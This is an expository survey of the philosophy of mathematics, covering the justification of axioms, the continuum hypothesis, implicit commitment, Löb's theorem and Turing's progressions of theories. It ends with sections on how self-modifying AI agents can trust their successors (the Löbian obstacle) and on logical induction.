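Heron accepts that consequences justify axioms but denies that the justification is entirely objective. He thinks set theorists compare axioms the way scientists compare theories that fit the evidence equally well, by virtues such as simplicity, unifying power and fertility. Whether an axiom unifies two fields is a fact about mathematics, but if one axiom unifies more and its rival is simpler, set theorists have to decide how much each virtue counts.

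Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists have no neutral formula for weighing these virtues. Heron argues that set theory cannot supply one either, because we cannot learn how to choose between theories from theorems about sets. Scientists can at least adjust their weighting when their predictions fail, but Heron sees no similar way to correct the weighting for axioms.

Two people could reason perfectly and know everything that follows from each axiom, yet accept different axioms because they weigh the virtues differently. They could then disagree about the continuum hypothesis without either having made a mistake. Heron concludes that some statements may be absolutely undecidable, meaning that even ideal reasoners could disagree about them.

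The argument matters only when virtues conflict. Heron grants that some comparisons need no weighting, but thinks that the ones set theorists are debating do. Mathematical results can also undermine the case for an axiom, when that case depends on a conjecture that turns out to be false. Heron mentions this possibility but leaves open whether it resembles a failed prediction in science.

One could defend Maddy by saying that depth is a single property, so there is nothing to weigh, but she has said that she "lumped a number of different notions together" under the name. Heron also finds that Maddy, in a 2015 discussion with colleagues, was less confident that judgements of depth are objective.

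Mathematicians disagree in such judgements. Barton and colleagues cite experiments in which Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked mathematicians to describe proofs. "Deep" went with aesthetic words such as "beautiful", while "fruitful" went with words about usefulness, so Maddy's umbrella term may cover different qualities. When the mathematicians rated a single proof, their scores on every scale ranged from high to low, and neither research area nor career stage predicted the scores. However, these experiments concerned proofs, and people might agree more about axioms. Some of the mathematicians may also have been right despite the disagreement.

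### Is V = L restrictive?

Mathematicians who reject V = L usually do so because it restricts the universe of sets. L contains only subsets definable in terms of earlier stages, whereas the concept of set seems to require all subsets. Sy-David Friedman and Ternullo (2015), in *The Search for New Axioms in the Hyperuniverse Programme*, include this requirement in what they call the maximal iterative conception. On this conception, every set that can form at a stage does form there, and the stages continue as far as possible.

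Barton and colleagues use this argument, which looks purely intrinsic, to show that intrinsic and extrinsic reasons are hard to separate. In 1947 Gödel suggested only that an axiom opposite to V = L might refute the continuum hypothesis. Scott then proved that V = L rules out measurable cardinals. In the 1964 revision, Gödel mentioned Scott's result and wrote that only an axiom asserting some maximum property would harmonize with the concept of set. Scott's theorem may have influenced a judgement that appears to be about the concept alone, though Barton and colleagues admit they lack the documents to prove it.

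One proposal is to replace the two kinds of justification with one, accepting an axiom because it explains other mathematics. Heron objects that nobody has said what it means for an axiom to explain something. Philosophers have mostly studied a different question, what makes a *proof* explanatory.

The restrictiveness argument is circular if it is meant to prove that V = L is false. Someone who accepts V = L thinks there are no sets outside L, so for them the axiom leaves nothing out. V = L also does not prevent anyone from studying large cardinals. By the theorem of Shoenfield that Meadows used, if V contains a transitive model of ZFC with a supercompact cardinal, so does L.

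Still, the two positions are asymmetric. Someone who believes in measurable cardinals can find a model of V = L inside V that contains all the ordinals, namely L. Someone who accepts V = L can find measurable cardinals only in models that leave out some ordinals or use a different membership relation, because L has no inner model except itself. Forcing is also one-sided. It adds sets but no ordinals, so it leaves L unchanged, and once some set lies outside L, forcing can't make V = L true.

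V = L is restrictive in a precise sense, because it implies that V is the smallest universe with the ordinals it has. To conclude that V = L is false, we also need the premise that V is as large as possible. Friedman and Ternullo think this premise comes from the concept of set. They are more cautious about particular axioms meant to express the premise, which they say the concept motivates but does not yet justify.

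### The continuum hypothesis and forcing axioms

The premise that V, the universe of sets, is as large as possible favours neither the continuum hypothesis nor its negation. The hypothesis says that there are exactly ℵ1 real numbers, where ℵ1 is the next infinite size after that of the whole numbers. Forcing can make it false by adding real numbers. Further forcing can make it true again by adding a function that pairs the real numbers with the ordinals below ω1, of which there are ℵ1. A larger universe may therefore have more real numbers or more such pairings.

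Forcing axioms, such as the proper forcing axiom described earlier, imply that there are more real numbers than the continuum hypothesis allows. They guarantee that, for any ℵ1 conditions of a suitable forcing construction, V already contains an object meeting all of them. A construction that builds an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s by fixing finitely many digits at a time shows why this refutes the continuum hypothesis.

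1. Suppose the continuum hypothesis is true. Then we can list all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s using only the ordinals below ω1 as positions.
2. For each sequence on the list, take the condition that the new sequence differs from it somewhere. However many digits we have already fixed, we can choose the next one to meet this condition.
3. There are only ℵ1 conditions, so by the forcing axiom, V contains a sequence that meets them all.
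4. This sequence is not on the list, which contradicts step 1.

With ℵ0 conditions instead of ℵ1, ZFC proves that the sequence exists, and the argument becomes a proof of Cantor's theorem that no list indexed by the whole numbers contains every real number. Forcing axioms thus extend a pattern that begins in ZFC, just as PD extends one for measurability. The pattern must fail by the time there are as many conditions as real numbers, but ZFC does not determine exactly where it fails.

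Martin's Maximum is the forcing axiom for the widest class of constructions for which such an axiom can be consistent. It implies that there are exactly ℵ2 real numbers, the number Gödel favoured for at least part of his life. It is consistent with ZFC if the existence of a supercompact cardinal is. Forcing axioms also settle questions from algebra and analysis. For example, a set of real numbers is ℵ1-dense if it has exactly ℵ1 members in every interval. The proper forcing axiom implies that any two ℵ1-dense sets have the same order structure, as Cantor proved for countable dense sets without end points. Under the continuum hypothesis, some ℵ1-dense sets have different order structures.

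Woodin proposed a different principle, written (∗), in the 1990s. Under (∗), every set of reals in L(ℝ) is determined, and a particular forcing construction over L(ℝ) produces every subset of ω1. The principle also implies that there are ℵ2 real numbers. For years nobody knew whether (∗) was compatible with Martin's Maximum. Asperó and Schindler (2019), in *Martin's Maximum++ implies Woodin's Axiom (*)*, proved that a slightly stronger form of Martin's Maximum implies (∗). They suggest that this may already fulfill Gödel's hope for natural axioms that refute the continuum hypothesis.

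The theorem removes the serious worry that two leading axioms against the continuum hypothesis might contradict each other. It also shows that (∗) is compatible with supercompact cardinals if those cardinals are consistent. But it is weaker evidence than the agreement between determinacy and large cardinals. Menachem Magidor, whom Asperó and Schindler quote, said that Martin's Maximum and (∗) have "the same intuitive motivation", namely that the universe of sets is rich. People who reject this motivation will not count the agreement between the two axioms as independent support for either.

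A similar idea supports the continuum hypothesis. If V is rich, we might expect statements that forcing can make true to be true already. The idea cannot cover every statement, because forcing can make the continuum hypothesis either true or false, so we must choose which statements it covers.

- Suppose it covers statements of the form "every set of size at most ℵ1 has a companion of size at most ℵ1 with a certain simple relation to it". One of these is that, for every list of ℵ1 real numbers, there is a real number not on the list. Forcing can make this true, so the continuum hypothesis is false.
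- Suppose it covers statements of the form "there is a set of real numbers with property P", where P mentions only real numbers. One of these is that some set codes an ordering of the real numbers of the kind the continuum hypothesis requires. Forcing can make this true, so the continuum hypothesis is true.

Theorems support both choices. If there are enough Woodin cardinals, (∗) is equivalent to a carefully stated version of the first choice. In 1985 Woodin proved that the second choice follows in full if the continuum hypothesis holds and there are enough large cardinals. Someone who prefers one answer needs a reason to care more about its class of statements, which is the kind of weighing Heron describes.

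Venturi and Viale (2022), in *What Model Companionship Can Say About the Continuum Problem*, use a general idea from logic to try to avoid the choice. The complex numbers complete ordinary algebra because every polynomial equation that has a solution in some larger field already has one there. They look for theories that complete set theory in a similar way, and show that if such a theory includes large cardinals and implies a specific number of reals, that number is ℵ2. But the result depends on which notions count as basic, and a set theory that assumes the continuum hypothesis can have a completion in which the hypothesis fails, just as the complex numbers contain a square root of −1 although the real numbers do not. The argument therefore needs the premise that the completed theory is the true one.

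### Woodin's change of mind

Woodin has argued both for and against the continuum hypothesis. *How Woodin changed his mind* (Rittberg, 2015) recounts that from 1999 to 2004 he argued that it was false. Woodin (2001) pointed to an asymmetry that appears if there are infinitely many Woodin cardinals. The simplest kind of evidence for the hypothesis would be a projective well-ordering of the real numbers of length ω1. Under that assumption, no such ordering can exist, because it would produce a projective set that is not measurable. But a projective counterexample to the hypothesis is possible. So if evidence this simple ever decides the question, it will decide it against the hypothesis.

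Woodin's fuller argument favoured theories whose truths forcing cannot change. Bellotti discusses objections to this standard, and the earlier worry about using stability under forcing as evidence for determinacy in L(ℝ) also applies to it. According to Kant, Woodin gave up the argument because it relied on a further conjecture, and work on that conjecture had reached a dead end.

Since 2010 Woodin has argued that the continuum hypothesis is true. His new case rests on the axiom V = Ultimate-L, which implies the hypothesis and is meant to combine the detailed structure of L with the strongest large cardinals. Rittberg describes this case as incomplete but notes that, in Woodin's view, it has turned some philosophical issues into precise mathematical questions. *How many numbers IV*, a forum post that reproduces a magazine article, quotes Woodin as saying that he is "considered a traitor"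 and that (∗) is "doomed". It also reports that Koellner doubts (∗) because one of its consequences seems strange.

The dispute is partly about what foundations are for. In Scientific American's *Dispute over Infinity Divides Mathematicians*, Woodin says that set theory is about understanding infinity, and that the numbers most mathematicians use are an insignificant part of the universe of sets. Justin Moore thinks foundations should be useful to mathematicians in other fields, and prefers forcing axioms for that reason. Both reasons are extrinsic, but they support opposite answers. A realist can say Woodin changed his mind as a scientist would when a research programme stalled. But his change also shows that an expert who knows all the main theorems can find either answer convincing.

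### What set theorists believe

Kant interviewed 28 professional set theorists between 2017 and 2019, roughly 8% of the profession. They worked in all the main areas of set theory, and 26 of them had posts in Europe or the United States. All held or had held permanent professorships, so the study does not cover younger researchers. Kant asked each what they thought of the search for axioms beyond ZFC. Eleven gave absolutist answers, typically that there is one universe of sets and that set theorists should look for the correct axioms. Eleven gave pluralist answers, and the other six gave answers that were not clearly either.

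The absolutists had mostly accepted large cardinals and PD, but they disagreed about whether to add a forcing axiom or V = Ultimate-L. Many pluralists saw no need to choose between axioms. Two absolutists dismissed some consistency proofs as a game, while one pluralist liked set theory because it leaves room to "play a little bit with further truths".

These answers count against Hamkins's claim that everyone's work reveals a multiverse. Absolutists use forcing too, but one explained that they regard the resulting models as objects inside a single universe. Seven of the eleven absolutists explicitly rejected the multiverse view, and none of the pluralists explicitly endorsed it. Kant agrees with Hamkins that the community as a whole will probably not adopt an axiom that settles the continuum hypothesis, but for a different reason. Kant thinks some set theorists will probably adopt such axioms,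 while the pluralists will not adopt any axiom beyond ZFC. Kant adds that the study counts against Maddy's attempt to base a single-universe view on set-theoretic practice, since many practitioners are pluralists.

According to *Independence and Naturalness in Set-theoretic Practice* (Kant, 2024), "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are philosophers' terms, and set theorists instead call axioms natural, plausible, obvious or useful. Someone who calls an axiom natural need not believe it is true.

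Pérez-Escobar, Rittberg and Sarikaya suggest in *Petrification in Contemporary Set Theory* that habit explains part of the resistance to settling the continuum hypothesis. They borrow Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that a regular practice can harden into a rule. Set theorists have become so used to building models in which the hypothesis holds and models in which it fails that they now expect any acceptable theory to leave it undecided. If so, the experience that Hamkins cites as evidence for many universes may partly reflect the methods set theorists learn.

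## What accepting a theory commits a reasoner to

Almost every mathematician accepts Peano arithmetic (PA). Someone who accepts PA also seems bound to accept Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, since it would be odd to rely on axioms while doubting that they are consistent. But PA does not prove Con(PA), so this step is not a deduction from PA. As mentioned in the first section, Koellner holds that any good reason to accept PA is an equally good reason to accept Con(PA). Philosophers have tried to explain why this is so, though some now doubt that it is. The same question arises for a computer program that acts only on what it can prove and must decide whether to rely on another program that reasons in the same way.

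### From consistency to truth

Con(T) is the weakest of several statements that express trust in a theory T. In order of increasing strength, they are:

- **Con(T):** no proof in T ends in 0 = 1.
- **The soundness schema:** all sentences of the form "if T proves A, then A", one for each sentence A in T's language.
- **The uniform soundness schema:** all sentences of the form "for every number n, if T proves A(n), then A(n)", one for each property A that T's language can express.
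- **Full soundness:** the single statement that everything T proves is true.

The soundness schema implies Con(T), because one of its sentences is "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and 0 = 1 is false. The converse fails, because a theory can be consistent without being sound. An example, given in the first section, is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent.

The uniform schema allows a further step, from particular numbers to all numbers. PA proves of each number separately, by calculation, that it is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. But PA cannot prove the general statement, Con(PA). *On the Concept of Arithmetic Consequence* (Gheorghiu, 2026) defines a notion of consequence on which a general statement follows from a theory whenever all its instances do. In this sense, Con(PA) follows from PA. However, nobody can check infinitely many instances, and the result depends on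 the language having no spare names. If the language has an unlimited supply of unused names, the new notion coincides with ordinary provability.

To state that PA is fully sound, meaning that all its theorems are true, we need a word for truth. Alfred Tarski showed that a consistent theory like PA cannot define truth for its own language, so we have to add "true" as a new term with its own axioms. One such axiom is that the negation of a sentence is true exactly when the sentence is not true. If we also allow induction for properties that mention truth, we can prove that PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, and so, by induction on the length of proofs, that every theorem is true.

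Logicians accept this argument as valid, but Zicchetti asks in *Soundness Arguments for Consistency and Transmission Failure* (2023) whether it could give anyone better reason to believe that PA is consistent. The argument relies on more induction than PA contains, so anyone who doubted PA would doubt the argument at least as much.

### Is there an implicit commitment?

Feferman thought that anyone who accepts a theory ought to accept its soundness on the same grounds. Philosophers call a general version of this claim the implicit commitment thesis. Under this thesis, accepting a theory commits a person to statements that the theory does not prove, such as its consistency.

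*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) argues for the thesis in cases where the axioms are mathematically certain, meaning that there are no mathematical grounds for doubting them. A ground for doubting the soundness schema, "if T proves A, then A", would require a plausible situation in which A follows from the axioms of T but is false. At least one axiom would also be false in that situation, so the axioms would not be certain. The soundness schema is therefore as certain as the axioms.

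Brauer's example of a theory we can be certain of is a very weak fragment of arithmetic, and he doubts that the argument extends to theories we only have good reason to believe. If justification always passed from axioms to whatever we deduce from them, nobody could ever be justified in believing an inconsistent theory, because nobody is ever justified in believing that 0 = 1. Frege would then have had no justification for his axioms even before Russell found the contradiction. The evidence for large cardinal axioms would also be insufficient, because we could have had most of it even if they were inconsistent.

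A different argument needs no certainty. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, start from two assumptions that look much weaker than the thesis:

- **Relisting:** if a simple procedure turns every proof in T′ into a proof in T, then accepting T brings with it all the commitments of T′.
- **Generalizing:** if elementary arithmetic shows that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all axioms of T, then accepting T commits one to "every number has A".

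Together they imply that anyone who accepts T is committed to its uniform soundness schema.

1. Take any property A and any particular numbers p and n. T proves the sentence "if p is the code of a proof of A(n) in T, then A(n)". If p is the code of such a proof, then T proves A(n). If it is not, T can verify this by calculation.
2. Let T′ be T with all these sentences added as axioms. T already proves them, so we can turn any proof in T′ into a proof in T.
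3. By generalizing, accepting T′ commits one to the statement that for all p and n, if p is the code of a proof of A(n) in T, then A(n). This is the uniform soundness schema for A.
4. By relisting, accepting T commits one to it as well.

Neither assumption has this effect alone. In *A Theory of Implicit Commitment* (2022), Łełyk and Nicolai argued that each step preserves justification, so a justified belief in the axioms leads to a justified belief in the schema. But the two assumptions are in tension, because relisting treats axioms and theorems as interchangeable, whereas generalizing is allowed only from axioms. Someone who wants to accept PA and nothing more could agree to generalize from PA's usual axioms but not from the relisted ones.

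The philosopher Walter Dean argues that such people can be reasonable. He calls a position epistemically stable if it gives a coherent reason for accepting a theory but no reason for accepting anything stronger. One example is finitism, which allows only reasoning about finite objects. William Tait identified its results with those of primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA. Brauer replies that finitists can accept each principle of this theory but cannot recognize the whole theory as one they accept, so the thesis does not apply to them. Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA has a privileged status among theories of arithmetic. Brauer concedes that this view refutes the most general form of the thesis, but not a slightly weaker one.

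These cases suggest that what people are committed to depends on why they accept a theory. In *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core*, Nicolai and Piazza (2019) argue that everyone who accepts a theory must accept a fixed core, which includes the claim that its axioms are true. Whether they must also accept the soundness schema depends on their reasons for accepting the theory. In *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, Castaldo and Głowacki (2024) argue that even people who use a theory only as an instrument take on some commitments, though weaker ones.

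The logician Volker Halbach goes further in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (2026), where he suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". On this view, people who accept PA quickly assume that it describes a definite structure, or add a theory of truth. They then put together an informal soundness proof and forget that they needed the extra assumption. This explains why the step from PA to Con(PA) feels so natural, and why people become less confident about theories for which they have no such structure in mind.

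### Löb's theorem

Trust in a theory T cannot come from a proof in T. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T contains elementary arithmetic and proves "if T proves A, then A", then T already proves A. The proof uses the second incompleteness theorem.

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A", and let U be T with not-A added as an axiom.
2. U proves not-A, so U also proves that T does not prove A.
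3. If U were inconsistent, T would prove A, because a contradiction from not-A amounts to a proof of A. U can reproduce this elementary reasoning, so by step 2, U proves that U is consistent.
4. By the second incompleteness theorem, U is inconsistent. So T proves A.

When A is 0 = 1, Löb's theorem gives the second incompleteness theorem. It also applies to sentences that are not obviously false, such as the continuum hypothesis. If ZFC is consistent, it does not prove the continuum hypothesis, so it does not prove "if ZFC proves the continuum hypothesis, then the continuum hypothesis is true" either. A theory that proved its whole soundness schema would prove every sentence, and so would be inconsistent.

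A reason to trust T must therefore come from outside T. It may come from a stronger theory, which then needs its own support, or from the kinds of evidence described in the earlier sections.

### Extending a theory by trust in it

In 1939, Alan Turing proposed using this limitation to extend a theory repeatedly. We start with a theory T0 that we accept and add its uniform soundness schema to get T1. If we trust T1 as well, we can add its schema to get T2, and so on. The theory Tω combines all of these, and adding its schema gives Tω+1. Turing used consistency statements and the plain soundness schema, and Feferman studied the stronger versions from the late 1950s onward.

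Turing proved that every true universal arithmetical statement is provable at stage ω + 1 of these sequences, provided that we describe the theory at stage ω in a suitable way. In his proof, we choose the description to fit the statement, and knowing that the description is correct requires knowing that the statement is true.

1. Suppose every number has some mechanically checkable property P. Write a program that lists the axioms of T0, T1, T2 and so on, while checking whether 0, 1, 2 and so on have P. If it finds a number without P, it adds an axiom stating that the theory it is listing is consistent. (A program can refer to itself in this way.)
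2. Call the listed theory U. Since every number has P, the program never adds the extra axiom, and U is just Tω.
3. If some number lacked P, U would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. Elementary arithmetic proves this conditional.
4. The theory at the next stage proves that U is consistent. By step 3, it proves that every number has P.

We can't use the proof to find out whether every number has P, because the description of U already contains the answer. We have good reason to trust U only if we know that it is the same theory as Tω, and we can know this only if we already know that every number has P.

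Logicians therefore restrict the sequences. One common rule allows a stage only after an earlier theory has proved that the ordinal numbering that stage is well-ordered. Starting from PA, we can then reach at least every stage below ε0, the ordinal in Gentzen's consistency proof. How far we can go depends on what we add at each stage. According to Halbach, adding a theory of truth leads much further than adding the uniform soundness schema. With a theory of truth, the limit is the ordinal Γ0, which Feferman identified as the limit of predicative mathematics. To go further, we need some other reason to believe that a larger ordinal is well-ordered.

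Repeating the step can also go badly wrong. One of Halbach's examples starts from PA with a truth predicate that applies to all sentences, including sentences about truth. The axioms require only that truth behaves properly with "not", "and" and "every". This theory proves no arithmetical statement that PA does not already prove. The trouble comes from adding the statement that everything the theory proves is true, then doing the same for each resulting theory.

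At every finite stage, the arithmetical theorems are true. But the theory that combines the finite stages proves of each number separately that it has a certain property, and also proves that some number lacks it. Adding the assumption that this combined theory is sound produces a contradiction, even though each step looked as reasonable as the one before.

Halbach points out that anyone who calls the starting theory unreasonable would need to say what makes a theory unreasonable. The example depends on a truth predicate that applies to sentences about truth. Halbach is still looking for a natural theory that becomes inconsistent after many additions of the soundness schema alone.

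Even when this method is safe, repeating it gives us no reason to believe in large cardinals, including inaccessible cardinals, which are among the smallest. If κ is inaccessible, everything that ZFC proves is true in the level Vκ, and so is ZFC's soundness schema. The same reasoning applies to the next theory and to every later one. ZFC with one inaccessible cardinal therefore proves the consistency of every theory that we can reach from ZFC in this way.

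### Agents that act on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied Löb's theorem to artificial intelligence in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They considered an agent that can build other agents or rewrite its own program, and they wanted its safeguards to survive such changes. They called an agent "tiling" if it would approve a successor very similar to itself, so that the same design repeats like tiles on a floor.

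Suppose an agent acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.

1. By examining the successor's program, the agent can prove "if the successor takes action b, then T proves that b is safe".
2. Before it builds the successor, the agent has to prove "if the successor takes action b, then b is safe".
3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
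4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T already proves that b is safe.

The agent would need the statement in step 3 for every action that the successor might take. It follows that T would prove all these actions safe, including any that are not, which is known as the Löbian obstacle. The agent could still approve a successor if it had predicted and checked each of the successor's actions in advance. But a more capable successor will find actions that its builder did not think of. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that an agent be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025).

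The difficulty is in approving the successor's actions in advance. If the successor instead supplies a proof before each action, the agent can check it, much as the kernel of a proof assistant checks proofs from any source, but then the successor can never act without the agent's check.

One way round the obstacle is to use the sequence T0, T1, T2 and so on in reverse. An agent that reasons in T5 can approve a successor that reasons in T4, because T5 includes the uniform soundness schema for T4 and so supplies the statement in step 3. That successor can approve one that reasons in T3, and so on down to T0, where an agent cannot approve any successor by this method. Each generation can prove less than the one before, which is a drawback if the machine is meant to improve itself. Starting at an infinite stage does not remove the limit, because no sequence of ordinals decreases for ever. An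 agent that reasons in Tω, for example, has to choose a finite stage for its successor.

In 2013, the mathematician Nik Weaver proposed another approach, which adds to PA a predicate for sentences that are assertible, roughly those a rational agent has sufficient grounds to assert. The resulting system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. If a successor acts only on proofs in this system, the agent can therefore prove that the successor's conclusions are assertible. Weaver suggested letting agents act on that basis.

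Löb's theorem does not block this, because the system does not include the principle "if A is assertible, then A". But without that principle, the agent has proved only that the claim "b is safe" is assertible, not that b is safe. The system cannot even prove that 0 = 1 is not assertible. If it could, it could also prove that 0 = 1 is not one of its theorems, which would prove its own consistency. So the system proves its own soundness only in a weak sense.

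### Trust without proof

People reason every day without a proof that their reasoning is sound, and this does not seem to be a mistake. In *On Reflection*, Horsten (2021) argues that they can be entitled to trust their reasoning without having justified that trust. He takes the idea of entitlement from the philosopher Crispin Wright, who holds that we are entitled to rely on a presupposition of our inquiries if we have no good reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would depend on assumptions that are no more secure. Wright applies this to the belief that there is an external world. Horsten applies it to the consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA) and describes how someone who already has good reason to accept PA could come to believe that it is consistent.

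1. The person notices that they are disposed to accept anything that PA proves.
2. They realize that if they found a contradiction in PA, they would have to give up some of its axioms. They must now either accept PA less firmly or believe that it is consistent.
3. If they choose to believe it, Gödel's coding lets them express the belief as the arithmetical sentence Con(PA).

Horsten thinks that this process can lead to knowledge of Con(PA), but that nobody is obliged to complete it. Someone who goes through the same steps with ZFC may feel unable to rule out a contradiction. It is then rational for them to accept ZFC more cautiously, even if this makes no visible difference to their work. The entitlement also depends on having good reason to accept the axioms in the first place. People who believe everything a guru says only because they assume the guru is holy are not entitled to believe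 that the guru is reliable. So a person's trust in the consistency of a large cardinal axiom can be no better founded than their belief in the axiom.

Halbach objects that no logic exam should accept Horsten's reasoning in place of a soundness proof. Logicians have made bad mistakes even in formulating systems of logical rules, so we shouldn't take soundness for granted. Horsten claims only that the process leads to belief in consistency, not in the soundness schema. But an agent that wants to approve a successor needs instances of the schema, so Horsten's argument would not be enough.

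A designer could still build default trust into a machine in two ways. The first is to add the soundness of T as an axiom, but then the machine reasons in a stronger theory, and the obstacle returns for successors that use that stronger theory. The second is to give the machine a fixed rule that it may build any successor that acts only on proofs in T. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the machine no longer has to prove that the successor is safe. But the rule is only as good as the designer's reasons for trusting T, and it prevents every later generation from adopting a better theory.

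A reasoner could also treat a theory's reliability as an empirical matter. People trust a calculator because it has given correct answers before and because they know engineers designed it to do so. A machine could likewise count a theory's record as evidence that it is sound, including the long absence of contradictions and the predictions that others have confirmed. Such evidence makes soundness likely but doesn't prove it, so an agent that acts only on proofs cannot use it.

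An agent that acts on probabilities could use it. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that chooses actions by their expected value has no incentive to rewrite itself. But in one of their proofs they assume that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

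## Models of a reasoner that learns which theories to trust

A machine that acts on probabilities could count a theory's record as evidence that the theory is sound. To do this, it must assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as it calculates, and standard probability theory provides no way to do either. Since 2013, researchers have developed mathematical models of reasoners that do both, and have proved theorems about what such reasoners come to believe about formal systems, including systems stronger than their own.

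### Why ordinary probability theory fails

Someone who knows which program a computer is running may still not know what it will output. They may not know the input, which could depend on a coin toss they did not see. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this empirical uncertainty, and observation removes it. Or they may know the input but not have had time to work out the answer. The paper calls this logical uncertainty, which only more thinking removes.

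Probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty. By its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Since this is a mathematical truth, 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so anyone who is sure that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally sure of the digit. By the same law, every theorem has probability 1 even before it is proved, so finding a proof doesn't change its probability. The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950.

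The usual defence of the laws of probability is that people who break them will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem that the bettor does not can also arrange such a loss. To be safe from every such bookmaker, a reasoner would already have to know all the consequences of its beliefs.

No computer program can calculate, to arbitrary accuracy, probabilities that obey these laws and give every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) probability 1.

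1. Go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and build a list of accepted sentences, making sure that the probability of all of them being true together stays above 0.
2. When we reach a sentence A, this probability divides between A and not-A, so at least one of them can join the list. Calculate both parts more and more accurately until one is clearly above 0, and add that sentence.
3. The list never becomes inconsistent, because contradictions have probability 0. It includes every theorem of PA and settles every sentence of arithmetic. But Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a list.

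Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study how far such probabilities are from being computable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a logic of induction whose language was rich enough for science and whose probabilities a learning machine could use. In Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 framework, every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1. Mercier and colleagues show that no formula of arithmetic can then define the probabilities. If one did, "A has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved impossible. If probability 1 is required only for provable sentences, a formula can define the probabilities, but no program can compute them.

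A reasoner that runs on a computer must therefore start with probabilities that break the laws and correct them as it calculates.

### The 2013 reflection principle

To judge its own reliability, a reasoner must also be able to refer to its own probabilities, which leads to a version of the liar paradox. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 1", and suppose the reasoner knows its own probabilities exactly. If it gives G a probability below 1, it knows that G is true and should give it probability 1. If it gives G probability 1, it knows that G is false and should give it probability 0.

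In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to keep nearly all of this self-knowledge. Let P(A) be the probability of A, and suppose the reasoner's language has a symbol for P. Their reflection principle is that, for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

The reasoner is certain that a sentence's probability lies within any interval around its true value, however narrow, but it need not be certain of the exact value. If P(G) were less than 1, there would be a rational number b between P(G) and 1, and the reasoner would be certain that P(G) is less than b. It would then be certain of G, which states that P(G) is less than 1, and this contradicts the assumption that P(G) is below 1. So P(G) is 1, and the reasoner is certain that P(G) is greater than 0.999, or any other rational number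 below 1. Because it is also certain of G, it wrongly believes that P(G) is less than 1, but this error is smaller than any positive rational number.

The four used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such probabilities exist. The work came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of safe AI. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, because a language that cannot contain its own truth predicate can still contain its own probability function.

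These probabilities also obey the ordinary laws of probability, so no program can compute them. The principle concerns self-knowledge rather than reliability, because a reasoner can know that it gives A a high probability without having any reason to think A is true.

### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues, also at MIRI, found a method they called logical induction, which a computer can carry out. The reasoner sets prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence A pays $1 if A is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n, written Pₙ(A), is the reasoner's probability for A on that day, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%.

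- **Theorems:** A slow program publishes theorems of some theory T. For example, by day n it may have published every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters.
- **Traders:** A trader is a program that decides each day which shares to buy and sell, given all the prices so far. It is efficient if its computing time on day n is at most some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot cause a sudden jump in what it buys.
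- **Exploitation:** Each day we value a trader's cash and shares under every assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but eventually exceed every amount.

A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share a day. It would risk only the money it spent before the theorem is proved, and after that it would gain 50 cents a day, so its total profit would grow without limit.

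Traders can profit without knowing which sentences are true. If a share of A and a share of not-A together cost 90 cents, a trader who buys both makes 10 cents whichever is true. Each trader therefore needs to notice only one kind of mistake in the prices.

Traders' orders must vary continuously with prices because prices and trades depend on each other. For example, a trader might bet on the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If it could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, it would trade at every price. But if its orders vary continuously, there must be a price between buying and selling at which it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues use this fact to find prices that meet the criterion.

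1. List all the efficient traders. Take the kth trader and any whole number b, and scale down its orders so that it can never lose more than b dollars. Combine these versions of all the traders into one fund, giving each the weight 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. The fund can never lose more than $2 in total.
2. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, there are prices at which the fund buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. On day n, search for prices close enough to these that the fund gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences are true.
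3. The fund's total gain over all days is then at most $1. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the fund would too, because it copies a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and its losses on the others are limited. So no efficient trader does.

### Prices that run ahead of proofs

The price of every sentence A converges to a limit, P∞(A). If the price kept moving up and down, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. These limits obey the laws of probability. They equal 1 for every theorem of T and 0 for every sentence that T refutes.

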